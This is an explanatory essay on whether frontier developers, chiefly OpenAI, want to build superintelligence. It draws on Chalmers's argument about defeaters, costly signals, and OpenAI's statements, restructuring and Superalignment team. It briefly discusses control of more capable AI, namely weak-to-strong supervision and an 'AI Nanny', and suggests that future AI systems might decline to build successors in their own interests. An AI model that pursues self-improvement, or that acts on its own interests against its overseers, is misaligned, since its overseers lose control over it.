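# How frontier AI developers have pursued AGI and superintelligence since 2023

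## Why it matters whether anyone wants to build superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Neither term has a settled technical definition, and companies often use their own. Since 2023, several frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the leading edge of capability, or have raised money to do so) have said they intend to build one or the other. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has had AGI in its mission for years and has since added superintelligence. Safe Superintelligence Inc. is named after its goal, and Meta, the owner of Facebook, used the word in the name of a new division.

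These declarations bear on an older philosophical question, which is whether superintelligence might never arrive because the people able to build it do not want to. Philosophers call this possibility disinclination. The conduct of the leading companies looks like direct evidence against it, but the strength of that evidence depends on what "wanting" means in the argument that uses the word.

### The argument for superintelligence

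The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, took up an idea that the statistician I. J. Good had published in 1965. Good imagined a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers recast the idea as premises and a conclusion, so that anyone who doubted it would have to say which step fails. He distinguished three levels:

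- **AI** is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

"AI" here is much stronger than the everyday word and close to what companies now call AGI. AI++ is also more demanding than the ordinary definition of superintelligence, since a system could outdo the best humans in nearly every field and still fall short of the comparison with the mouse. The argument then runs:

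1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. Soon after there is AI, absent defeaters, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after there is AI+, absent defeaters, there will be AI++.
4. Therefore, before too long and absent defeaters, there will be AI++.

The time limits are deliberately loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon after" meaning within decades. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

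He gave two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and the emulation would behave with human-level intelligence. The other is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it much faster.

The premise that AI leads to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Most software is extendible. Sexual reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Chalmers thinks AI will come either from an extendible method or from one that soon helps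 people find an extendible method.

He makes Good's reasoning precise for the step to AI++. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. If every system in the series can build a successor that is more intelligent by at least δ, a long enough series will pass any given level of intelligence. This assumes a "proportionality thesis", that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could be false. If a 10 per cent gain led to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent and so on, the series would level off about a fifth above its starting point without reaching superintelligence.

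### What counts as a defeater

The argument so far concerns what people and machines could do, and the phrase "absent defeaters" addresses whether they will do it. Chalmers defines a defeater as whatever stops people or machines that are able to create intelligent systems from using that ability. He doesn't count everything that would prevent superintelligence, because the argument would then conclude only that superintelligence will come unless something stops it, which is close to trivial. A hard ceiling on possible intelligence, for instance, is not a defeater, because it would mean the ability was missing rather than unused.

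His three examples are disasters, such as a nuclear war that might set technology back enormously; disinclination, where people might turn out not to want such systems; and active prevention, where some people might stop the research by legal, financial or military means.

In a footnote, Chalmers sorts these examples using a theory of action in which anyone who has the capacity to do something, is sufficiently motivated and is in reasonably favourable circumstances will do it. So when the capacity exists and nothing happens, there was either a motivational defeater (insufficient motivation) or a situational defeater (unfavourable circumstances). Disasters are situational defeaters, and so are shortages of energy or money, though he concedes that a bad enough shortage may mean the capacity was never there.

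Disinclination is plainly motivational, but Chalmers also counts active prevention as a motivational defeater, because such a defeater can be either an absence of motivation or a contrary motivation. This looks wrong for a company whose laboratory the government has just closed, since the company is still motivated to continue. The classification makes better sense if the agent is humanity as a whole, part of which has decided against the project. It also means that developers' eagerness is evidence only of their own motivation, not of whether parliaments, courts or armies want to stop them.

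Motive matters in this argument because Chalmers, who is broadly sympathetic to the idea of an intelligence explosion, thinks that if one fails to happen, the most likely reason is that somebody did not want it. He considers three kinds of obstacle. There might be no capacity that amplifies itself in the way Good described, such a capacity might grow without improving the other abilities people care about, or there might be defeaters. He thinks defeaters are the most serious obstacle and judges that "the most likely defeaters are motivational", though he adds that it is far from obvious that there will be any.

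### Disinclination and reluctance

Given the footnote, disinclination must mean that those who could build superintelligence are too weakly motivated to build it, not just that they dislike the idea. Reluctant developers want to slow down or stop, but are still motivated enough to continue. For example, someone who dreads the dentist but keeps the appointment is reluctant, while someone who never books one, even though the practice is next door and free, is disinclined.

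An executive may sincerely prefer that nobody build superintelligence and still prefer building it to watching a rival do so. Such reluctance makes no difference to Chalmers's argument. Chalmers reports that when he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, somebody asked whether the American government might try to prevent AI or AI+ because of the risks. The consensus was that it would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. On that reasoning, the more dangerous the technology looks, the stronger the motive to have it before anyone else. A developer's public worry about superintelligence is therefore weak evidence of disinclination. Reluctance can deepen into disinclination, but outsiders may not be able to tell until a developer stops.

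Disinclination alone would block superintelligence only if every group able to build it were disinclined. Chalmers writes that as the event draws closer "most humans" may be disinclined to create AI or AI+, but most humans could not create either. Their unwillingness would stop the work only if it spread to the few who can, or if it became law, which would be active prevention. Chalmers discusses a parallel point about machines. A defender of the argument might say that a single AI+ that greatly values creating still greater AI+ would overcome any motivational defeater. He allows that this may be right if that system is the first AI+, but if others precede it, they may be able to control it and block the path. Similarly, the existence of one determined company is enough to refute a claim of universal disinclination, though others may still prevent that company from finishing.

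Motives can also change "as the event draws closer." A company that eagerly pursues superintelligence while it is years away may lose its nerve when it is months away. Defeaters can arise at any stage, including the last, when the builders may be AI+ systems rather than people. Such systems might decline to create successors because they were designed to, or because they saw that successors were not in their interests. The conduct of today's companies is no guide to what those systems would do.

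### How little the debate said about motive

Chalmers's critics mostly did not focus on motivational defeaters, the kind he thought most likely. A symposium on his paper drew 26 contributions, which he answered together in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). There he briefly describes motivational defeaters as disinterest or a decision not to create successor systems. He counts about seven of the contributions as wholeheartedly sceptical. The objections he reports from them are about whether a machine would lack understanding, embodiment or culture, whether the brain is too complex to emulate, and whether computers belong to a lower mathematical class than minds. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen came closest to discussing motive when he suggested that machines' lack of values might slow an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that an AI living in a rich enough environment would not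 lack values.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz predicted that catastrophe would be a defeater. He borrowed Nick Bostrom's argument that we are probably simulated, since simulated beings would vastly outnumber unsimulated ones. Prinz inferred that our superintelligent creators are likely to destroy us before we reach AI++ and become a threat to them. Chalmers answered that most simulations would probably run unobserved, like existing ones left running overnight to gather statistics, and that these would pose little danger to their creators. Prinz also mentioned more ordinary ways in which humanity might destroy itself, such as disease and weapons. Chalmers replied that this might be so, but that he had concluded only that superintelligence will come absent defeaters.

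Active prevention got slightly more attention. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ system that would monitor the world and block further attempts to build AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but doubted that a nanny could be built in time. He argued that it would be harder to build than an ordinary system of equal intelligence, so a more intelligent ordinary system would probably exist by the time the nanny did. A single breakaway project could also ruin the plan. His worry assumes that somebody will want to go ahead.

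There are general reasons to assume that someone will want to build superintelligence. People are curious, and human-level AI would give power to whoever had it. More specifically, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) observed in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, that some leading companies explicitly aim to build general-purpose human-level AI, and that developers who reach it will have strategic and economic incentives to go further.

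Their evidence for the aim was two sentences from company websites. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described its "long term aim" as solving intelligence by developing AGI. OpenAI wrote that it believed its research "will eventually lead to" AGI, which appears to be a forecast rather than an aim. Neither sentence goes beyond AGI, so Bales and colleagues rely on incentives to extend the argument to superintelligence. But a company with an incentive to build something may not want to build it. The case against disinclination needs more evidence than this, and much more has become available since 2023.

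### From conduct to motive

Set out in steps, the inference from the developers' conduct is this:

1. Frontier developers say that they aim to build superintelligence.
2. They organise themselves and spend money in ways that fit that aim.
3. So they are motivated to build superintelligence.
4. So disinclination does not stop them from building it.

Companies' statements and actions are on record, but they vary. Some companies speak only of AGI, and some use "superintelligence" for something weaker than the usual meaning. Inferring motives from conduct is less certain, because a company that wanted only to sell useful software might behave in much the same way. The last line of the argument requires the strong reading of motivation in Chalmers's footnote, meaning motivation sufficient to produce the act, and it holds only for these developers at this time. Even if every step is sound, the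 argument does not show that superintelligence will exist, since the companies might lack the capacity, run out of money, or be forbidden by a government to build it.

Evidence of developers' aims comes from their statements, organisational decisions and spending. The statements include charters, official posts, filings, memos and remarks by chief executives. The organisational decisions include founding a company for one purpose, opening a laboratory, changing a legal structure and hiring away a rival's researchers. The most important spending is capital expenditure, which is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres, chips and power supply.

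Words are the weakest of these, for a familiar reason. A company that needs investors and scarce researchers gains by sounding ambitious whether or not it means what it says. Students of international relations have long faced the same problem with governments, whose threats and promises are also cheap to make, and their answer is the idea of a costly signal. In a 2023 brief for CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied it to AI. They define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price on backing down or failing to make good. They distinguish four mechanisms:

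- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment before an audience that will notice if the sender breaks it.
- **Sunk costs** are built into the commitment from the start.
- **Installment costs** fall due in the future, for as long as the commitment lasts.
- **Reducible costs** are paid up front, but the sender can offset them over time.

The brief's examples mostly concern safety and restraint, such as public commitments to test models or investment in testing facilities, but the same categories fit the pursuit of superintelligence. A chief executive who publicly announces the goal has tied their hands a little. A finished data centre is a sunk cost, and a contract to buy computing power for years ahead is an installment cost. But a data centre is also a reducible cost, since its owner can use it to serve ordinary chatbots or rent it out, so it is weaker evidence of what the owner wanted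 it for.

An act is good evidence that a company means to build superintelligence if doing it would hurt a company that had no such aim. The amount spent is not enough to judge by. An observer should multiply the odds that a company has this aim by the ratio between how likely the act is if the company has it and how likely the act is if the company does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of companies with this aim would sign a huge contract for chips, and so would 60 per cent of companies interested only in selling AI products. The ratio is 1.5, so an observer who started at even odds should end at 60 per cent. Now suppose that 20 per cent of the first group, but only 1 per cent of the second, would refuse to sell any product until they had built superintelligence. The ratio is 20, and the same observer should end at about 95 per cent. The refusal would be much stronger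 evidence, even though it might cost far less than the chips.

Restraint can be judged in the same way. A developer gives up little by promising to slow down under conditions that may never arise, but it loses ground to competitors if it actually delays a training run. CSET also warns that signals are noisy and sometimes unintentional, and that companies may weigh what they give up differently from governments. Observers can also read a motive into an act that had some other purpose.

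### Why the record starts in 2023

DeepMind and OpenAI were both aiming for AGI well before 2023, as were others. Baum (2017), who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), made the first survey of such projects and found 45 active ones in 30 countries. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* defined AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains and noted that people had long called it the "holy grail" of the field.

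Three years later, McKenna Fitzgerald, Aaron Boddy and Baum repeated the exercise in GCRI's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* and counted 72 projects in 37 countries. Most of the increase over the earlier count came from better searching. With the improved method, the team found that 70 projects in 36 countries had been active in 2017. Of those, 57 were still active in 2020, and 15 new ones had started. The team treats 72 as a lower bound because it relied on published information and may have missed some projects.

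Dozens of groups were already trying to build AGI, which is evidence against a general lack of interest. This evidence is limited, because disinclination in Chalmers's sense concerns people who are able to build AGI, and even a group with no prospect of building it can want it. The largest project had more than a hundred times the staff of the smallest. GCRI found no large government projects, including military ones, and saw a modest shift from universities to private companies between 2017 and 2020.

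The survey also gives reason not to take stated goals at face value. The most common were to benefit humanity and to advance knowledge. Profit was rarely a stated goal of corporate projects, though GCRI says many were presumably pursuing it. Because the survey relied on published statements, it could not establish how many were.

From 2023, leading developers began to say that they expected or intended to build superintelligence, not only AGI. They also founded companies, reorganised old ones and committed sums that few earlier projects could have raised. This provides a new kind of evidence, because for the first time researchers can compare a company's stated aim with its organisation and the money it has committed. These companies also have a serious claim to the capacity that Chalmers's argument requires.

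## OpenAI: from an AGI mission to superintelligence

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory to develop artificial general intelligence. By 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling it a superintelligence research company before anything else. Over that decade OpenAI explained its aims in public more often than most companies do, but its explanations changed, and its conduct fits some of them better than others.

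### The mission and the definition of AGI

OpenAI set out its basic aim in its 2018 Charter, which says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so the test is the work a system can do rather than its intellect. This is stricter than the ordinary meaning of AGI because it requires autonomy and better-than-human results. Read literally, it may even require capable robots, since much valuable work is physical. It is looser in that it leaves out tasks nobody pays for. A system could also meet the definition without being superintelligent, since it could beat most workers at most jobs without being far beyond the best of them.

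The mission does not strictly commit OpenAI to building anything. The company wrote that it would try to build AGI directly, but would also count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. OpenAI still regarded building as a necessary means to the mission. It argued that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence AGI's effect on society, and that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough.

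American nonprofits also state their mission each year on a tax return. OpenAI's *Form 990 (2023)* (2024) gave the mission as building general-purpose AI that "safely" benefits humanity. Its *Form 990 (2024)* (2025) gave it as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Fortune (2026) reported the removal of "safely" as a reason for concern that the company, now restructured for profit, would put less weight on safety. But the new wording is almost the same as the Charter's mission sentence, which never contained "safely", though the sentence after it mentions safe and beneficial AGI.

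The later form also dropped the word "build", a change that bears more directly on motive. The mission had been to build the technology, and it became only to ensure that the technology turns out well. A reader with only the tax forms would conclude that OpenAI's declared intention to build AGI weakened in 2025, but Altman's own statements became much stronger that year.

### "Planning for AGI and beyond" and Scott Alexander's criticism

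In February 2023, three months after releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company kept its mission but now defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition no longer mentioned economic work, and it is closer to what Chalmers calls AI+ than to human-level AI. OpenAI expected progress to continue past AGI, which it called a point along a continuum. It described the transition to a world with superintelligence as perhaps the "most important—and hopeful, and scary—project in human history". OpenAI hoped to contribute an AGI aligned with human flourishing, but it did not yet claim the whole project as its own.

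OpenAI also wrote that the benefits of AGI were so great that stopping its development forever was neither possible nor desirable. It promised to release stronger systems gradually, become more cautious as they approached AGI, act as if the risks were existential, and change its plans if the balance of benefit and harm shifted. It favoured independent audits before releases, and thought that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they use to train models.

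The blogger Scott Alexander responded that year on Astral Codex Ten, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. OpenAI seemed to him to be putting off caution until later. He asked readers to imagine an admirable statement on climate change from ExxonMobil, promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once the climate became a real danger. Until then, the company would keep pumping oil, with no regrets about the past and no agreed way to tell when the danger had come.

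Alexander conceded that the analogy is imperfect, because every fraction of a degree of warming does some harm, whereas chatbots might be harmless until AI crosses some threshold. But he argued that harmless products can still "burn timeline", because they speed up the whole field and leave less time to learn how to control dangerous systems. The expected date for superintelligence on the forecasting site Metaculus had recently moved from about 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected an overreaction, but if the new date was right, researchers had eight years instead of twenty.

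OpenAI's best reply in its own texts is that gradual release is itself the precaution, because people discover how a system fails by using it while the stakes are low, and governments get time to regulate. OpenAI also wrote that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, so holding back capability could hold back safety too. Three years later, Altman (2026) added an example in *Our principles*. OpenAI had once worried about publishing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model (the weights are the numbers that a model learns in training). The worry turned out to be misplaced, but it led the company to its strategy of releasing systems step by step.

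Alexander pointed out that OpenAI's passage on gradual release supports a much slower schedule than the one OpenAI was following. A company that wanted society to adapt would release one system, then wait until people had adjusted to it and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot for its search engine Bing in February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 within months.

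Alexander then offered stronger arguments on OpenAI's behalf. A responsible developer with a two-year lead might do best to save it, and slow down only when dangerous systems are near and there is more to learn from studying them. Fast research now might use up the easy improvements in algorithms, so that later progress would depend on giant computers that are slow to build and hard to hide. An early scare might also prompt governments to act while there was still time. Alexander doubted all of these arguments. Leads had not lasted. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. The plan also needed companies that were racing now to slow down later, when they would have more to lose by it.

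The benefits of gradual release are a good reason not to develop AI in secret and unveil it all at once, but they do not justify OpenAI's speed. OpenAI also set no threshold for changing course, and Alexander asked who would decide when the Charter's conditions applied. He still welcomed the statement because it contained something like commitments that people could hold the company to.

### The case for building superintelligence

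In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever defined superintelligence as future AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They also asked why OpenAI was building the technology at all, given the dangers.

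OpenAI gave two reasons for building superintelligence. The first was that the technology would lead to a far better world, with astonishing economic growth and help with problems that people cannot solve alone. The second was that it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence". The first is a reason to want superintelligence, whereas a developer with only the second might build it reluctantly while preferring that nobody did.

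OpenAI argued that stopping the development of superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail, because the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, the number of groups trying is growing quickly, and it lies on the path that technology is already following. The company concluded, "So we have to get it right."

Falling cost is the strongest of these premises. To use invented numbers, if the necessary training run costs $1 billion today and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $1 million in ten years. Governments could at first enforce a ban by watching a handful of companies, but later they would have to watch thousands of organisations. This is a good reason to doubt that a permanent ban would hold, but a much weaker reason to doubt a five-year ban, because the run would still cost about $30 million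 when the ban ended.

The same text contains proposals that would need much of the same enforcement. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast capability grows each year. They also wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect every project above some threshold, and hoped that tracking compute and energy would make this practical. Inspectors who can hold growth to a fixed yearly rate can probably hold it to a very low one. A defender could fairly reply that a slowdown gives people less reason to cheat than a ban and needs to last only until safety research catches up, but would then have to drop the claim that the only alternative to going ahead is to police the whole world.

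Even if others will certainly build superintelligence without OpenAI, the company needs a further premise to justify taking part: that the outcome will be better if OpenAI is among the leaders. The Charter contains a version of that claim, but the argument about stopping does not support it.

Taking part also affects the premises, because a successful new developer adds one more group to the field and attracts others. Alexander complained that founding OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind ruined the plan of people worried about AI in the early 2010s, who had wanted above all to avoid a race. If he is right, OpenAI's founders were citing a trend they had helped create. The trend was still real, and by 2023 one company's withdrawal might not have changed it much.

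The founders' argument also depends on the benefits being so attractive that somebody will always want to go ahead. They offered little evidence for this beyond the number of groups already trying, which is roughly the evidence GCRI's surveys had collected.

### Altman turns the aim to superintelligence

By December 2024 Altman was playing down AGI. Time reported his guess that it would arrive sooner than most people thought and "matter much less", and that superintelligence would still be a long way beyond it. A month later, in *Reflections*, a post on his personal blog, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and was beginning to turn its aim "beyond that, to superintelligence". He wrote that the company loved its current products but was "here for the glorious future". He meant superintelligence in its "true sense", though he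 did not define it.

This is the clearest change in OpenAI's stated goal. Its chief executive named superintelligence as the target, whereas in 2023 the company had treated it mainly as something coming that the world had to prepare for.

Altman went further in June 2025, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that "before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company". He suggested first solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably act on what people collectively want, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. In December, in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), he wrote that in another decade "we are almost certain to build superintelligence". Because he is the chief executive forecasting what his own company will build, the forecast is hard to separate from an intention. In July 2026 Fortune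 (2026) quoted him calling the prospect "hugely positive" and saying that he was excited to get to work on it.

These statements were easy to make, and OpenAI needed to attract investors. Altman wrote in the January post that the founders had never expected to need "such a crazy amount of capital".

In a livestream in October 2025, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set target dates for automating the company's own research. They wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Altman warned that they might fail. The Information's reporter singled out how specific the prediction was. These dates bind the company slightly, because anyone can check whether it has met them. The targets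 also concern the step that Good's intelligence explosion depends on, a machine that can improve machines.

### What changed in the 2026 statements

OpenAI's tone changed in 2026. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman listed democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The document included the mission but omitted the Charter's definition of AGI and its statement that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. Euronews (2026) noted that it also omitted the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to AGI. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August, so it is unclear whether the principles replaced or supplemented it.

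The main addition was a concern with concentrated power. Superintelligence appears once, as something that a few companies might come to control. The stated goal is for "truly general AI" to reach as many people as possible. Altman said a belief in universal prosperity explained conduct that he admitted looks weird, such as buying huge amounts of compute while revenue was relatively small. Under "adaptability" he reserved the right to change the principles and promised to be open about when and why. Reserving that right makes all of them weaker as commitments.

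In *Built for broad benefit*, published in June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) named three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and a "personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. They did not use the word "superintelligence." They wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want," because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people should keep setting direction and deciding what is worth doing.

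This rules out less than it seems to, because OpenAI had never declared the aim it was disowning. The Charter referred to "most" economically valuable work, not all of it, and a system can outperform people at a job without deciding which jobs matter. The first of the three goals is itself a plan to automate a great deal, and Altman and Pachocki expected AI's contribution to AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. They did soften the earlier target of a true automated researcher by March 2028. They now believed that AI systems, working with the staff, might be doing "a significant fraction" of the research by then.

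TechRadar, in *Entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, pointed out that the plan appeared on the day OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, and thought it might read as public relations. The suspicion is reasonable, but it also applies to the earlier statements, because a company has reason to sound ambitious when it is recruiting researchers, just as it has reason to sound reassuring before it goes public. Altman was still enthusiastic about superintelligence in July, so the change of vocabulary in June is weak evidence that OpenAI's aim changed.

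Much of the caution OpenAI promised was still to come. In April Altman expected "periods" when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems before going further. In June he and Pachocki wanted an international organisation that could slow development "when needed", which again raised Alexander's question about who decides.

### The Superalignment team

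OpenAI's most specific early promise about superintelligence concerned safety. In July 2023 it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction, and that nobody at the company knew how to control it. Existing training methods depend on people judging what a model does, and people cannot reliably judge systems much smarter than themselves. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, run it on vast amounts of compute, and use it to align stronger systems. OpenAI gave itself four years and pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date".

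OpenAI's pledge covered a fifth of the chips it had in July 2023, which looked like a sign of serious commitment because they would be expensive to give up. The pledge did not cover chips the company would buy later, so if its total grew tenfold, the pledged chips would make up 2 per cent of it.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 (he later founded his own company), and Leike resigned two days later. OpenAI told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Kahn (2024) interviewed six people who knew the team's work for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune investigation. All six said that the team never received anything near the promised amount and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one,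 but a source said that the shortage delayed its more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, but Leike supported part of the account under his own name. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five of the sources said the problem grew worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Another said it had existed from the beginning. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. Altman and Brockman publicly thanked Leike and argued for rigorous testing of the models then in development, with less emphasis on theoretical work about future ones.

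Whether OpenAI broke its pledge depends on how the 20 per cent was to be counted, and according to one of Kahn's sources, nobody had settled that. It could have meant a fifth of the compute in each of four years, or 5 per cent a year, or very little until the last year. OpenAI had also pledged the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and expected several teams to contribute. A defender could say that in May 2024 the company still had three years to deliver. But a pledge this hard to check cannot constrain a company much, and closing the team removed the most obvious way to check whether the compute was being provided.

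The episode is fairly good evidence of how OpenAI ranked this kind of safety work, but poor evidence that the company wanted superintelligence. Leike complained about the priority given to products, which an ordinary software company would also put first. A company in a hurry to build superintelligence might also have left the team short of resources.

### The restructuring of October 2025

*Planning for AGI and beyond* had described three safeguards in OpenAI's structure. The Charter promised to help other developers in the late stages of AGI development instead of racing them, a nonprofit controlled the company, and a cap limited what shareholders could earn, so that nobody would have a reason to chase unlimited profit and "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous".

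OpenAI removed its profit cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also weigh a stated public purpose. In *Built to benefit everyone*, board chair Bret Taylor (2025) wrote that OpenAI's nonprofit would now be called the OpenAI Foundation and would hold shares worth about $130 billion. The Foundation still controls the company and can appoint and remove its directors, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Both the Foundation and the company kept the AGI mission. Before the deal, OpenAI held nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware and changed its plans as a result.

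Investors who put in very large sums want a share of very large gains, which a cap on returns would limit. A company pursuing superintelligence would need that much money, but so would any fast-growing company with an enormous computing bill. The new structure also changed the incentives of the Foundation, which is supposed to restrain the business. The Foundation's stake grows with the company's success. Taylor presented this as an advantage because the money will pay for philanthropy, starting with a $25 billion commitment to health and to protecting society against AI's risks. But a decision to hold the business back could also reduce the Foundation's own funds.

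### AGI in the Microsoft contract

For several years, the arrival of AGI would have had legal consequences. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025), and in return received rights to its technology, but only to technology developed before AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) traces the terms from 2019, when OpenAI spoke of licensing its "pre-AGI technologies".

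The AGI clause is some evidence that both OpenAI and Microsoft took AGI seriously, because companies do not usually write an outcome into a contract unless they think it is possible. The clause was also useful to OpenAI in negotiations, since until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

The two companies had apparently dealt with part of this problem in private. The Decoder, relaying a report in The Information, described an agreement under which AGI had to outperform people at most commercially valuable work and also generate the maximum returns due to early investors, about $100 billion. In Willison's account of the same report, the systems only had to be capable of generating those profits. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit before 2029. The profit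 condition makes sense as protection for investors, who would keep their rights until OpenAI could pay what it owed them, but it is weak evidence of what the researchers were trying to build.

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced new terms with Microsoft. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI without OpenAI.

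Most of this lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. In April OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft, now subject to a total cap, would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence would still run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

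Under the October terms, verified AGI in 2028 would have ended the revenue sharing two years before the new date. OpenAI gave up that possibility in exchange for a limit on the total and the freedom to sell its products through any cloud provider. Its managers would have had less reason to make that trade if they had been sure of convincing the panel soon. OpenAI had therefore probably come to value predictable business terms more than AGI as a legal milestone, though it could still want AGI as a technical achievement just as much.

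### Automating AI research

OpenAI's words and actions match most closely on the automated researcher. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that by its own measurements it had reached its "research intern" goal on time. The goal was a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, AI agents were putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in the research organisation, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

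More effort does not necessarily mean more progress, and people still chose what to work on. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents produced. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher has broadened since 2023. The Superalignment team wanted it to work on alignment, while OpenAI now wants it to advance AI in general, with alignment as one of its uses. OpenAI argues that the two goals go together because the same system could find ways to control its successors. It could also build those successors, which is how I. J. Good expected superintelligence to arrive.

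A company that only wanted to sell software would also use coding agents, since they are among its products. But it would be less likely to make an automated AI researcher its top goal and to measure its progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This conduct is therefore stronger evidence than the restructuring or the Microsoft contract that OpenAI wants superintelligence, though probably not by a large factor, because faster research also makes better products.

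OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know how to get all the way to full recursive self-improvement safely, and that good reasons to automate research did not justify pursuing rapid self-improvement. By then it had paused some training after a security incident that summer, so it was showing at least some of the caution that Alexander had found missing. In November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but also wanted limits on how far superintelligence outstrips people. These are signs of reluctance about the final steps to superintelligence, though in September OpenAI was still reporting strong progress towards its March 2028 target.

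## Safe Superintelligence Inc.: a company with one product

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, left the company in May 2024 and a month later founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. SSI has never sold anything. OpenAI's motives are harder to judge because it also sells a very popular chatbot, and most of what would help it reach superintelligence would also help it sell more.

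### The founding statement

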